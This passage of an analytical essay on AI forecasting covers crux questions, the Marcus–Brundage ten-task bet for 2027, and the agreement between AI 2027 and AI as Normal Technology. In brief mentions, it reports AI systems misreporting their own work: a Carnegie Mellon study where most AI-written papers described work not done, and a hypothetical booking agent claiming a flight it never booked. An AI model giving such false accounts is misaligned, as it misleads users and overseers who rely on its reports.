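The search may have missed better questions, and the researchers invite readers to find them. They also argue that a question able to close most of a large gap probably does not exist, since the people involved would already disagree less. Logically, this is too strong. Their own explanation of the scoring uses an invented pair who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 40% but agree on what explosive economic growth by 2030 would imply for it. Learning whether that growth occurred would remove 99% of their disagreement. But this pair also disagrees sharply about the growth itself,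 giving it a 1% and a 44% chance, and few of the real participants had a sharp near-term disagreement that also bore on catastrophe.

The researchers scored each question separately and did not ask how people would react to several surprising answers at once. The institute's companion project, *Conditional Trees* by McCaslin and colleagues, uses AI experts' forecasts to build a tree of conditional probabilities from questions chosen to be as informative as possible about AI risk. The first question splits the future into two branches, and the forecaster then answers the next question separately in each. The experts' suggestions also went into the pool of candidate cruxes for the 2023 study.

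Asking about two events together can reveal information that single questions hide. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a one-in-six chance that METR will find dangerous abilities, and an even chance that a law requiring tests will pass whether or not it does. If METR finds them, the risk is 20% with the law and 40% without it. If it doesn't, the risk is 22% with the law and 18% without it, because passing the law would then suggest that officials had seen something alarming. Overall, the risk is 21.7% with or without the law, so the law looks worthless as a crux, even though the risk after a METR finding is twice as high without it.

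Trees require even more conditional forecasting, the skill that participants found hardest. A full tree of five yes-or-no questions has 32 end points, and each needs a forecast that assumes five hypothetical answers.

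## The Marcus–Brundage bet on the end of 2027

A conditional tree keeps the answer to each question separate, but the bet Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made in December 2024 combines ten questions into one result. Marcus is a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October and expected rapid progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* gives the terms. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If it can do fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

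| Task | What AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Films | Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about characters and plot |
| 2. Novels | Reliably answer questions about new novels, including what the text only implies |
| 3. Short lives | Write biographies and obituaries as good as those in the New York Times, without obvious inventions |
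| 4. Video games | Learn the basics of almost any new game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| 5. Legal briefs | Write persuasive briefs without inventing any cases |
| 6. Code | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines without bugs from a plain-language description, not by joining existing libraries |
| 7. Books | Write fiction and non-fiction worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help |
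| 8. Screenplays | Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, with little or no human help |
| 9. Science | Make paradigm-shifting discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help |
| 10. Proofs | Translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

A panel acceptable to both men will decide the bet, with wide discretion and perhaps months to deliberate. The judges will consider whether AI could do a task at modest cost, roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so a task could count even if no company had tried it. Ten separate systems, each built for one task, would not count, although some tailoring is allowed. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking because they didn't want the result to depend on robots.

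### What the odds reveal

Brundage is risking $20,000 to win $2,000, so he needs a 20/22, or about 91%, chance of winning to break even. His public statements suggest he was that confident. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts, quotes him as very roughly expecting AI "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027".

Marcus's side of the bet is attractive to anyone who gives AI less than a 91% chance, so his acceptance is almost no evidence about his timeline. He and Brundage later warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. They also promised to donate their own stakes whoever wins, so the bet only decides who picks the charities. The break-even point is still 91% if they would have donated the money anyway, but losing matters less, especially to someone who also values the other man's charity.

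Many people with short timelines should have preferred Marcus's side. Kokotajlo gives AGI only a 27% chance by 2028. Taylor quotes the blogger Scott Alexander as expecting AI to be able to replace more than half of humans within five years, yet Alexander agreed in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For January 2025* (2025) that Brundage had given Marcus terms that were too generous. A later post on Astral Codex Ten put the chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027 at 25%. Someone who gave Brundage the same 25% chance of winning the ten-task bet would expect to gain $14,500 for charity by taking Marcus's side.

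About a week after the announcement, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. A forecaster can agree with them and still have a short timeline. If she gives AGI a 17% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and adds 15 percentage points each year after that, her median falls early in 2030.

If a sceptic gives Brundage a 2% chance of winning and this forecaster gives him 17%, a win for Marcus favours the sceptic over the forecaster by a factor of 0.98/0.83, or 0.24 bits. It favours the sceptic over Brundage by at least 3.4 bits. That would count heavily against Brundage's forecast, but onlookers would learn very little about whether AGI is five years away or forty.

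### Eight out of ten

AI can fail two of the tasks and still reach the pass mark. Three of the tasks call for work worthy of a major prize, so AI must succeed at one or more of those, and if it succeeds at only one, it must also succeed at all seven others. The next table uses invented figures to show how this affects the overall probability, assuming that success at one task is independent of success at the rest.

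| Chance for each of the seven other tasks | Chance for each of the three prize-level tasks | Chance of at least eight |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 89% | 91% |
| 95% | 50% | 74% |
| 95% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.02% |

The chance in the first row is roughly what Brundage needs to break even. A forecaster in the third row is nearly certain of success on each of the seven other tasks but still gives Brundage only a 20% chance, close to the Metaculus figure. The tasks are not really independent, because one improvement in a model could help with several. But even if the seven were certain to succeed or fail together, this forecaster's figure would rise only to about 26%.

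The forecasters in the last two rows disagree sharply about ordinary and expert work, but the bet's result would show little of this disagreement. If the sceptic in the last row is right, the bet will almost certainly end with fewer than eight successes and give about 0.3 bits of evidence in the sceptic's favour. Scoring the seven tasks separately would give about 8 bits on average if they were independent, and 1.2 bits even if they all succeeded or failed together. Barnett and Besiroglu's list had the opposite problem, since two milestones out of seven were enough for the sceptics to lose.

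Alexander worried that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 but narrowly fail to write a Pulitzer-quality book, and that Marcus would then claim victory over the optimists. He estimated that most people would put such a discovery at about the 95th percentile of fast progress. Marcus would need more than the one failure Alexander mentioned to win the bet, though. Brundage would still win if AI failed at both the book and the screenplay but managed everything else. One more failure, on obituaries for instance, would give Marcus the bet even though the world had changed enormously.

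### Is the bar higher than AGI?

Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Several readers thought they would show much more. One commenter under their post wrote that the prize-level tasks verged on superintelligence, since hardly any human can do them. Another proposed testing whether AI could do a month of an IT department's work without human help, which is much closer to the remote jobs that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil had argued about.

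The readers are right on the usual definition of AGI, because very little human cognitive work consists of writing prize-winning novels. An AI could replace almost every office worker and still fail tasks 7, 8 and 9. Failure would therefore be weak evidence against AGI, even though success would be good evidence for it.

The bar is fairer as a test of the boldest forecasts. Taylor quotes Anthropic's expectation that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Someone who believed that would have little reason to object to a task that requires one Nobel-quality discovery.

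### The tasks in late 2026

Taylor judged at the end of 2025 that AI could perhaps pass the test on novels, and Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of AI passing it before 2030 at 99%. The film test is harder, and 24 Kanal's *Отчет Стэнфорда*, a Russian-language account of Stanford's 2026 AI report, lists understanding video among the things models still do badly. Judges also need to decide what counts as a correct answer when viewers disagree about an ending. Marcus said he would accept "hard to say" with a good account of both possibilities. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 could easily expect AI to pass both tests by 2027, so the tests separate the two sides poorly.

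The obituary and legal brief tasks both depend on whether AI can stop inventing facts. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, September 2026) still named avoiding invention as something smart people usually manage and machines don't. One commenter on the bet thought a program that checked each claim before the user saw it might be enough. Another pointed out that the terms do not say how many clean documents AI has to produce, which could decide the result. A system that invents a case in one of every hundred briefs has an 82% chance of writing 20 clean briefs in a row, but only a 13% chance of writing 200. These tasks may divide the two sides more than films and novels do, because some sceptics regard invention as a basic defect of language models, while many optimists regard it as an engineering problem.

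**Video games.** The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes why GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed at ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026. The models noticed what individual actions did but could not work out the rules, and they often mistook a new game for Tetris or Breakout. Scores had risen enormously by September, but ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based puzzles, while the bet covers almost any new video game. Of the ten tasks, this one is closest to the demonstration that Cotra and Erdil said would change their forecasts, so its result would be worth knowing regardless of the other nine.

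**Code.** TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) describes OpenAI's own assessment, in which agents finished 46% of those tasks without help but only 25% of the work on software for running models. Work that looked complete could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to fix. This is well short of writing reliable, bug-free programs of 10,000 lines. Line count is also a poor measure of difficulty. A commenter noted that an operating system's core is far harder to write than a copy of a blogging site, and that a line of Prolog can do the work of hundreds of lines of Cobol. The concerned and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study gave similar forecasts for nearly the same task, so it would probably not separate short- and long-timeline forecasters well.

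**Proofs.** Marcus and Brundage narrowed this task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about its original wording. AI must now correctly convert the proofs in all 20 papers, drawn from different areas of mathematics, into a form that a computer can check. The proofs may rely only on results that existing formal libraries contain or that take little extra reading to reach. A system with a 95% chance of converting each paper correctly would pass only about 36% of the time. The Next Web reported in October that many of OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers came with proofs in Lean, a formal proof language. Translating somebody else's proof is probably harder, since an author can choose a route that is easy to formalise. Erdil gives progress in mathematics little weight, so he could expect AI to succeed here without changing his timeline.

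**Science.** Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* (2026) credits an internal OpenAI model with solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous questions that carry a large reward, and then several hundred other open problems. If the proofs are verified, they are the best evidence that AI has reached prize level at anything. But there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the judges would have to decide whether proving an old conjecture counts as paradigm-shifting.

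Evidence from other sciences is much less favourable. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine leading AI systems 15 open problems in areas such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 papers the systems produced met all the conditions set by the scientists who supplied the problems. About 114 failed a check for scientific honesty, mostly because the systems described work they had not done. GPT-6 Astra graded the papers, though it also took part and came first. The scientists agreed with its judgments of scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. Still, a somewhat unreliable grader probably doesn't explain such a lopsided result.

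**Books and screenplays.** There is little direct evidence on these tasks, and judging them will depend more on taste than judging the others. One commenter suggested a blind test in which judges try to tell AI's books from prize-winning ones. *hurtling through 2026*, a review of predictions posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an easier test: whether AI could turn one paragraph of instructions into an original text adventure with ten hours of excellent play, or an outstanding visual novel. The author consulted two AI models, and both said it clearly could not yet. People with short timelines may disagree among themselves about these tasks as much as they disagree with sceptics, because an AI could be superb at AI research and still write dull novels.

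Marcus had predicted that no system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he said he had been right and that the true number might be zero. Taylor graded the prediction as correct too. As of September 2026, Marcus still put the count at approximately zero, which looks too low if AI can already answer questions about novels. He is counting what AI has solved, but the judges will decide what it could do with $1 million and ten weeks of work. Even a generous judge would have trouble finding eight, because of the prize-level tasks and the reliability requirement.

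### Marcus's offers to Elon Musk

Marcus had tried to arrange simpler bets with Elon Musk, who wrote in 2022 that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against him, and others raised the pool to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, said that AGI would have to pass at least three of five tests. Four of these, on films, novels, code and proofs, reappeared in the bet with Brundage. The fifth was working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk did not respond.

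By the time of the Brundage bet, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. If that question used the 2022 list, as seems likely from the number, the forecasters thought Musk would have won. Metaculus also gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning the Brundage bet, which had a deadline two years earlier and a much higher bar. These forecasts are consistent, but readers who treat either bet as a verdict on AGI could draw opposite conclusions from them.

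In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus offered him another bet, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the stake to $10 million. Musk did not accept that bet either. Taylor graded Musk's forecast as mostly false, adding that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge.

An offer to bet on AGI itself avoids the argument over whether novels or obituaries are good proxies for it, but the bet can be settled early only against someone who expects AGI very soon. If Musk gave his 2025 forecast a 60% chance and Marcus gave it 1%, its failure favours Marcus by 1.3 bits. Against a forecaster who expected AGI around 2030 and gave 2025 only a 3% chance, the same failure favours Marcus by 0.03 bits.

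On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. All ten tasks in Marcus's bet with Brundage are digital and have the same deadline, so if Musk is right, Brundage should win easily. Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars, and two days later wrote that Musk had not responded.

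## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: agreement until AGI

Two forecasts of AI's future appeared two weeks apart in April 2025, and both reached far more readers than their authors expected. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes, month by month, how AI could automate its own development and become superintelligent during 2027. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and forecasts that its effects will take decades.

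That July, Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. The participants tried to find near-term events on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised when they failed. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who was also there, then brought the two teams together to write down what they agreed on. The magazine Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025.

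### A year or several decades

In a June 2025 debate with Narayanan on the Limitless Podcast, Kokotajlo explained how he thinks superintelligence will arise. AI first takes over programming, which speeds up research until AI can do all of it. Faster research then produces superintelligence, by which he means AI at least slightly better than the best humans at every relevant cognitive task.

Kokotajlo's group estimated that AI research would go about 25 times faster once AI matched the best human researchers. It based this partly on asking researchers at AI companies how much they would slow down if they had less computing. AI staff who work 30 times faster on the same machines are like a company moving at 30 times the speed with a thirtieth of the computing, so the group used the answers to decide how much to subtract from the speedup. Kokotajlo expected the economy to look ordinary until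 superintelligence arrived, and then to become able to run without people in about a year. He expected governments to help by cutting regulation, because each would fear losing to the other. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, put the start of the self-improvement loop two to ten years away.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new capability to its social effects into four stages. Narayanan's slides about the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with an example from software. Researchers train a language model, a company builds a code editor around it, individuals start making simple apps, and eventually the industry changes so that programs can be tailored to each user. The last stage is the slowest because business models, laws and norms have to change. Earlier stages also have to wait for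 lessons from later ones. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, in Second Thoughts, shows why this wait matters by contrasting two systems. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars have to learn from field trials, and after some twenty years of development they were still not available on freeways or in snow.

Narayanan told Kokotajlo that speeding up one step of a process moves the bottleneck to another. People once thought the internet would make knowledge work ten times faster because nobody would have to look up facts in a library, but looking up facts was only one part of the work. Kokotajlo agreed that bottlenecks were extremely important, but he thought an army of superintelligent AIs would get through them in about a year.

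Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as a recommendation as well as a prediction. Newman, whose analysis they reviewed before he published it, reduces it to a prediction that there is no fast route to AI general enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice to keep people supervising AI. This makes the view harder to test. If a government handed its factories over to AI against Narayanan and Kapoor's advice and growth then surged, it would be unclear whether the prediction or the recommendation had failed.

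### Eleven shared statements

The joint essay depends on its definition of strong AGI, which is AI that can learn, adapt, generalise, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Such an AI could do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Of the essay's eleven statements, the first five are forecasts and most of the rest concern policy.

| Shared statement | Kind | What the two sides still dispute |
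|---|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | Forecast | The *AI 2027* side thinks it may stop being normal somewhat earlier |
| 2. Strong AGI developed and deployed soon would not be normal | Conditional forecast | Whether a laboratory could build it without long feedback from the real world |
| 3. Most existing benchmarks will soon saturate | Forecast | How closely scores track useful work |
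| 4. AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade | Forecast | How long the failures will last |
| 5. AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | Forecast | Whether something far bigger will quickly follow |
| 6. AI alignment is unsolved | Judgement about the present, with policy advice | Whether other controls could contain strong AGI |
| 7. AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems | Policy | Whether people might safely hand over some decisions later |
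| 8. Transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial | Policy | Nothing stated |
| 9. Governments must be able to track the AI industry | Policy | Nothing stated |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Policy | Nothing stated |
| 11. A secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and governments should look out for one | Policy | Whether self-improvement would explode or stall for lack of real-world data |

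The first statement means that when AI automates a task, the people who used to do it can probably move to another task. Research speeds up, but not dramatically, because something else becomes the bottleneck. Industries hand work over to AI gradually, as they come to trust it.

Both sides thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best humans on every benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They thought it might do so even on ARC-AGI-3, where scores have since climbed steeply. Because both sides allowed for such progress, it does little to support either view.

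Both sides expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. OpenAI's mathematics papers of October 2026 already put the last part in doubt, if the proofs hold up. Both sides would then have been wrong, which would help separate them only if one had been less confident.

According to the essay, the *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. That wording fits Kokotajlo, whose median was 2030, better than Larsen (2033) or Lifland (2035). In April, seven months earlier, their medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031 respectively. This shift of two to four years also lengthened the period that both camps expected to look normal.

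### Why observations before the threshold count for little

Suppose that two forecasters agree about everything that will happen as long as strong AGI has not arrived. Each forecaster's probability for an event is then

P(event) = P(event without AGI) × P(no AGI) + P(event with AGI) × P(AGI).

If two forecasters agree on how likely an event is with AGI and without it, they can disagree about the event only to the extent that they disagree about whether AGI will arrive first. Suppose the event is AI saturating a certain benchmark by the end of 2028, which both think is 70% likely without AGI and certain with it. One gives AGI a 20% chance by then and the other gives it 1%. Their probabilities for saturation are therefore 76% and 70.3%, so saturation would favour the forecaster with short timelines by a factor of only 1.08. The expected evidence is about 0.01 bits, less than half the amount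 from Ana and Ben's 60–50 question.

Even that small amount comes entirely from worlds in which AGI has arrived. If it hasn't, the benchmark result has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, as does every other result on which the forecasters' conditional forecasts agree, so the only evidence left is the absence of AGI. Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance of AGI by 2028. If that date passed without AGI, a sceptic who had given it 1% would gain 0.44 bits of evidence over Kokotajlo, however much or little AI had improved.

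Bottlenecks explain why two very different theories could agree so closely before the threshold. If AI does a share s of some work instantly, and people move over to the rest, the work goes 1/(1 − s) times faster. A commenter under the joint essay asked whether the world would still be normal if AI did 60 to 70% of the tasks in AI research while people supplied the creative ideas. By this formula, research would go at most 2.5 to 3.3 times faster, and a 25-fold speedup would require AI to do 96% of the work. The formula is crude, since it assumes that doing more of the automated work can't reduce the need for the rest. But it shows how most of the acceleration in *AI 2027* could come from automating the last few tasks, after a long period in which a sceptic and an enthusiast would see much the same thing.

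The point at which the two theories diverge is less sharp than the essay's headline suggests. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* side says that AI will become less normal as it approaches strong AGI. If AI takes a long time to go from matching top humans at most jobs to matching them at nearly all jobs, they expect the change to begin before strong AGI exists. The two theories would then predict different things for some time before strong AGI.

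As in Kokotajlo's dispute with Erdil, the earliest differences would appear inside AI companies, where outsiders can't easily see them. The essay's eighth and eleventh statements recommend rules requiring companies to report what their latest models can do. Those rules would also produce data that might separate the two forecasts.

### What "possible" can hide

The joint essay gives almost no probabilities. Its forecasts use phrases such as "we believe it is possible" and "none of us would be that surprised", which people can accept while assigning quite different probabilities.

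The authors say they would not be that surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They mean as reliably as a human travel agent, who may pick an inconvenient departure time but won't send the customer to London. An AI might get lost in the website, fail to book anything and then claim that it had booked the flight.

According to a footnote, Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* coauthors think developers will fix such flaws plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take much longer. Suppose Kokotajlo gives reliable booking by the end of 2029 a 35% chance and Narayanan gives it 10%. These figures are invented, but both fit the essay's wording, since neither man would be very surprised by failure.

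| By the end of 2029 | Kokotajlo | Narayanan | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI books flights as reliably as a travel agent | 35% | 10% | 1.8 bits for Kokotajlo |
| It does not | 65% | 90% | 0.47 bits for Narayanan |

One item on the list of agreements would provide about 0.24 bits of expected evidence if Narayanan is right and 0.33 if Kokotajlo is. Either figure is several times what the Olympiad bet offered on Christiano and Yudkowsky's final probabilities. The item could therefore be a better test than that bet, which the two took months to find, but nobody can tell until both sides write down their probabilities.

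The AI Futures Project complained that it could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to commit to a date for strong AGI. It estimated their view at 50 to 100 years, based on their comparison with the gap between industrialisation and electrification, but stressed that this was only a guess. According to the later joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Under the essay's definition of strong AGI, that puts its arrival after 2075.

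*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads Narayanan's comments differently. It takes them to mean that AI will develop gradually into something like AGI over the next few decades, and argues that "normal" is the wrong word for that. The joint essay partly supports this reading, since it says that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run. But automating most cognitive tasks is a very different threshold from automating virtually all jobs, so we can infer little about one from a forecast of the other.

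### Two accounts of the present

Narayanan told the podcast's hosts that people predict different futures partly because they interpret the present differently. His example was the disagreement over whether people are adopting AI quickly, which data should be able to settle.

The AI Futures Project thinks professionals are clearly adopting AI quickly. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor look at how people use AI. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for tasks that included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after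 ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

Both sides also discuss a survey which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, because a government official could take a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. Each side can therefore claim that it would have predicted the survey's results.

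Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that each side seems to become more certain of its own interpretation as more evidence comes out. Such evidence would have a negative "value of discrimination", in the Forecasting Research Institute's terms, so more surveys of the same kind would probably not help much.

The two sides also disagree about whose adoption matters. The AI Futures Project concentrates on the AI companies, the government and the military, and argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace. Narayanan thinks the decisions that matter are those of hospitals, banks, schools and law firms, which he expects to be careful. He pointed out that a court made Air Canada cover a customer's losses after its chatbot misinformed the customer about the airline's policies, and he expects such liability to hold back careless deployment. If a survey in 2028 found that hospitals were still using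 AI only for notes, Narayanan could count it as support for his view, but Kokotajlo would hardly need to change his forecast.

### What each said would change his mind

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that progress in AI's abilities bears much on their view. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, interest in their essay surged, and they told the new readers that they might have misunderstood it. They expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly, so they wrote that a disappointing model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view and a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical. On this account, nearly every benchmark result has a likelihood ratio of 1 by design, so it favours neither their forecast nor a faster one.

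That position is consistent, but few early observations could count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor did make one prediction that seems easier to disprove. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project replied that nothing suggests human ability is near the limit, because the best forecasters have improved repeatedly since the 1980s, but it conceded that forecasting was a well-chosen example.

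Narayanan and Kapoor then explained that they were comparing AI with trained teams using simple computational tools, not with unaided humans. They noted that advances in AI could improve both the AI and the teams. A better AI forecaster might therefore leave the gap unchanged if people could use it too. After reading the other side's response several times, they still could not work out exactly where the two camps disagreed about this prediction.

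Narayanan and Kapoor did name one event that would count against them. If AI achieved recursive self-improvement, repeatedly improving its own design, they would think it more likely that their whole thesis was wrong. The AI Futures Project calls recursive self-improvement its key disagreement with them. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation in AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment, but says that the slopes of Mount Everest are continuous too. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how steep a rise counts as recursive self-improvement. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research are the obvious evidence to use.

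Even a steep rise might not settle the argument. Narayanan said in the debate that an army of AIs would bring only slight gains in most of the economy. He made an exception for AI research, which he called a purely computational problem, so he could accept that AI had made its own development much faster and still expect law and medicine to change slowly.

Narayanan accepted Kokotajlo's summary of their dispute, which was that Narayanan doubted both that superintelligence would arrive soon and that it would transform the economy quickly if it did. As an alternative to his own forecast, Kokotajlo described a future in which the current wave of progress peters out into useful applications and automated AI research never really takes off. He said he might agree with Narayanan in that case, but he gave no measure of what would count as petering out.

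Narayanan's clearest concession was that superintelligence by the end of 2027 would show his side to be "massively wrong on the timelines". This is hardly a separating observation, because it is the outcome in dispute. Their forecasts for 2030 did differ. Kokotajlo expected that the world would probably be "utterly radically transformed" by then, while Narayanan did not foresee large-scale job replacement. Five months later, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, so even that difference had begun to shrink.

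They also told the hosts when they would give up. Kokotajlo said he would probably retire and spend time with his family once companies had superintelligent AI and were using it to lobby governments. Narayanan said he would retire earlier than that, if national policy revolved around a race to AGI. His condition could be met well before AGI, but it is about when he would lose hope that people will make the right choices, not how soon the technology will work.

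Cotra and Narayanan discussed a more technical crux in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation in Asterisk. Cotra restated Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. A system such as a travel-booking agent has to learn from real failures, so its developers must wait for data, and people may not want to be test subjects. The limit would weaken if models could learn in simulation and transfer the skill to the real world. The demonstration with an unfamiliar video game that Cotra proposed in 2023 would test much the same ability. The AI Futures Project makes a related argument that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and nothing obvious stops a future AI from learning with as little data.

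Whether AI can learn real tasks from a few examples may be the most promising question for separating the two forecasts, because it can be measured and bears directly on why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow development. They think each round of progress has to wait for the last one to spread. An AI that mastered many real tasks after a handful of examples would undercut that reasoning. They could still argue that laws, habits and institutions will limit the use of AI, but their forecast of slow development would have lost much of its support.

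Narayanan and Kapoor think it is hard to hold a position between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology. They regard each as a coherent worldview and warn that anyone who mixes the two risks contradicting themselves. They also think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. Yet in the same post they say that a reader can coherently accept their arguments about the economy and reject those about safety, so some mixing is possible. Lifland's median of 2035 is closer to Kokotajlo's than to anything Narayanan has suggested, but it allows for many years of AI as a normal technology first.

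Narayanan and Kapoor raise the possibility that nobody will know AGI has been built, even after the fact. They regard AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, so a model that impressed its makers in the laboratory might not qualify. The AI Futures Project could therefore declare the normal period over while Narayanan and Kapoor saw no reason to.

The joint essay ends with a promise to keep working on metrics that would distinguish the two futures in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor also planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early-warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. They think such abilities are necessary for large effects but not always sufficient, and said that if AI reached them, their claims about outside barriers would face a much harder test.

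In 2026 *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, again argued against Narayanan and Kapoor. A commenter said it seemed to repeat the AI Futures Project's reply from the year before. The essay's author saw that reply only after publishing, and found it interesting that a year of new evidence had led to some of the same points. Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted a year of rapid technical progress and gradual adoption.

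## Whether the two groups forecast the next year differently

Kokotajlo and Narayanan are only two people, and others with the same timelines may not agree as closely about the next few years. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of a much larger group by the website AI Digest. It asked people to predict AI's progress during 2025, and to name the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI that could do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. One aim was to learn whether people with short or long timelines would predict 2025 more accurately.

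### What 421 people expected of 2025

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project after 2025 ended.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (an expert's reference solution scores 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
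| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults to fix | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, tasks from security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

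The median forecast was too high on one benchmark, too low on two and almost exactly right on the other two. Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did.

The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% was close to the eventual result partly by luck. Three weeks into the survey, OpenAI announced o3, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who had already answered and about 10 points too high among those who answered later. The announcement moved the typical forecast by about 40 points, a large shift for a question due to resolve in a year.

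### Different forecasts, similar accuracy

The median respondent expected human-level AI in 2030. People who expected it by then tended to forecast higher benchmark scores for the coming year than people who expected it later. Epoch AI shows this difference on FrontierMath. Part of the gap may reflect when people answered, since o3 could have shortened someone's timeline and raised their FrontierMath forecast in the same week.

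Neither group was clearly more accurate. On the five benchmarks, the earlier group had an average accuracy score of −0.014 and the later group +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time. This implies a standard error of roughly 0.085, so the data would also fit a true advantage of 0.24 for the later group or 0.09 for the earlier one.

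Two groups can make different forecasts and still score the same if the result falls midway between them. Suppose the short-timeline group had forecast 46% for FrontierMath and the long-timeline group 35%. The result was 40.7%, so both would have missed by about the same amount. Differences in accuracy also partly cancelled out across the five benchmarks, because lower forecasts were closer on SWE-bench and higher forecasts were closer on Cybench and OSWorld.

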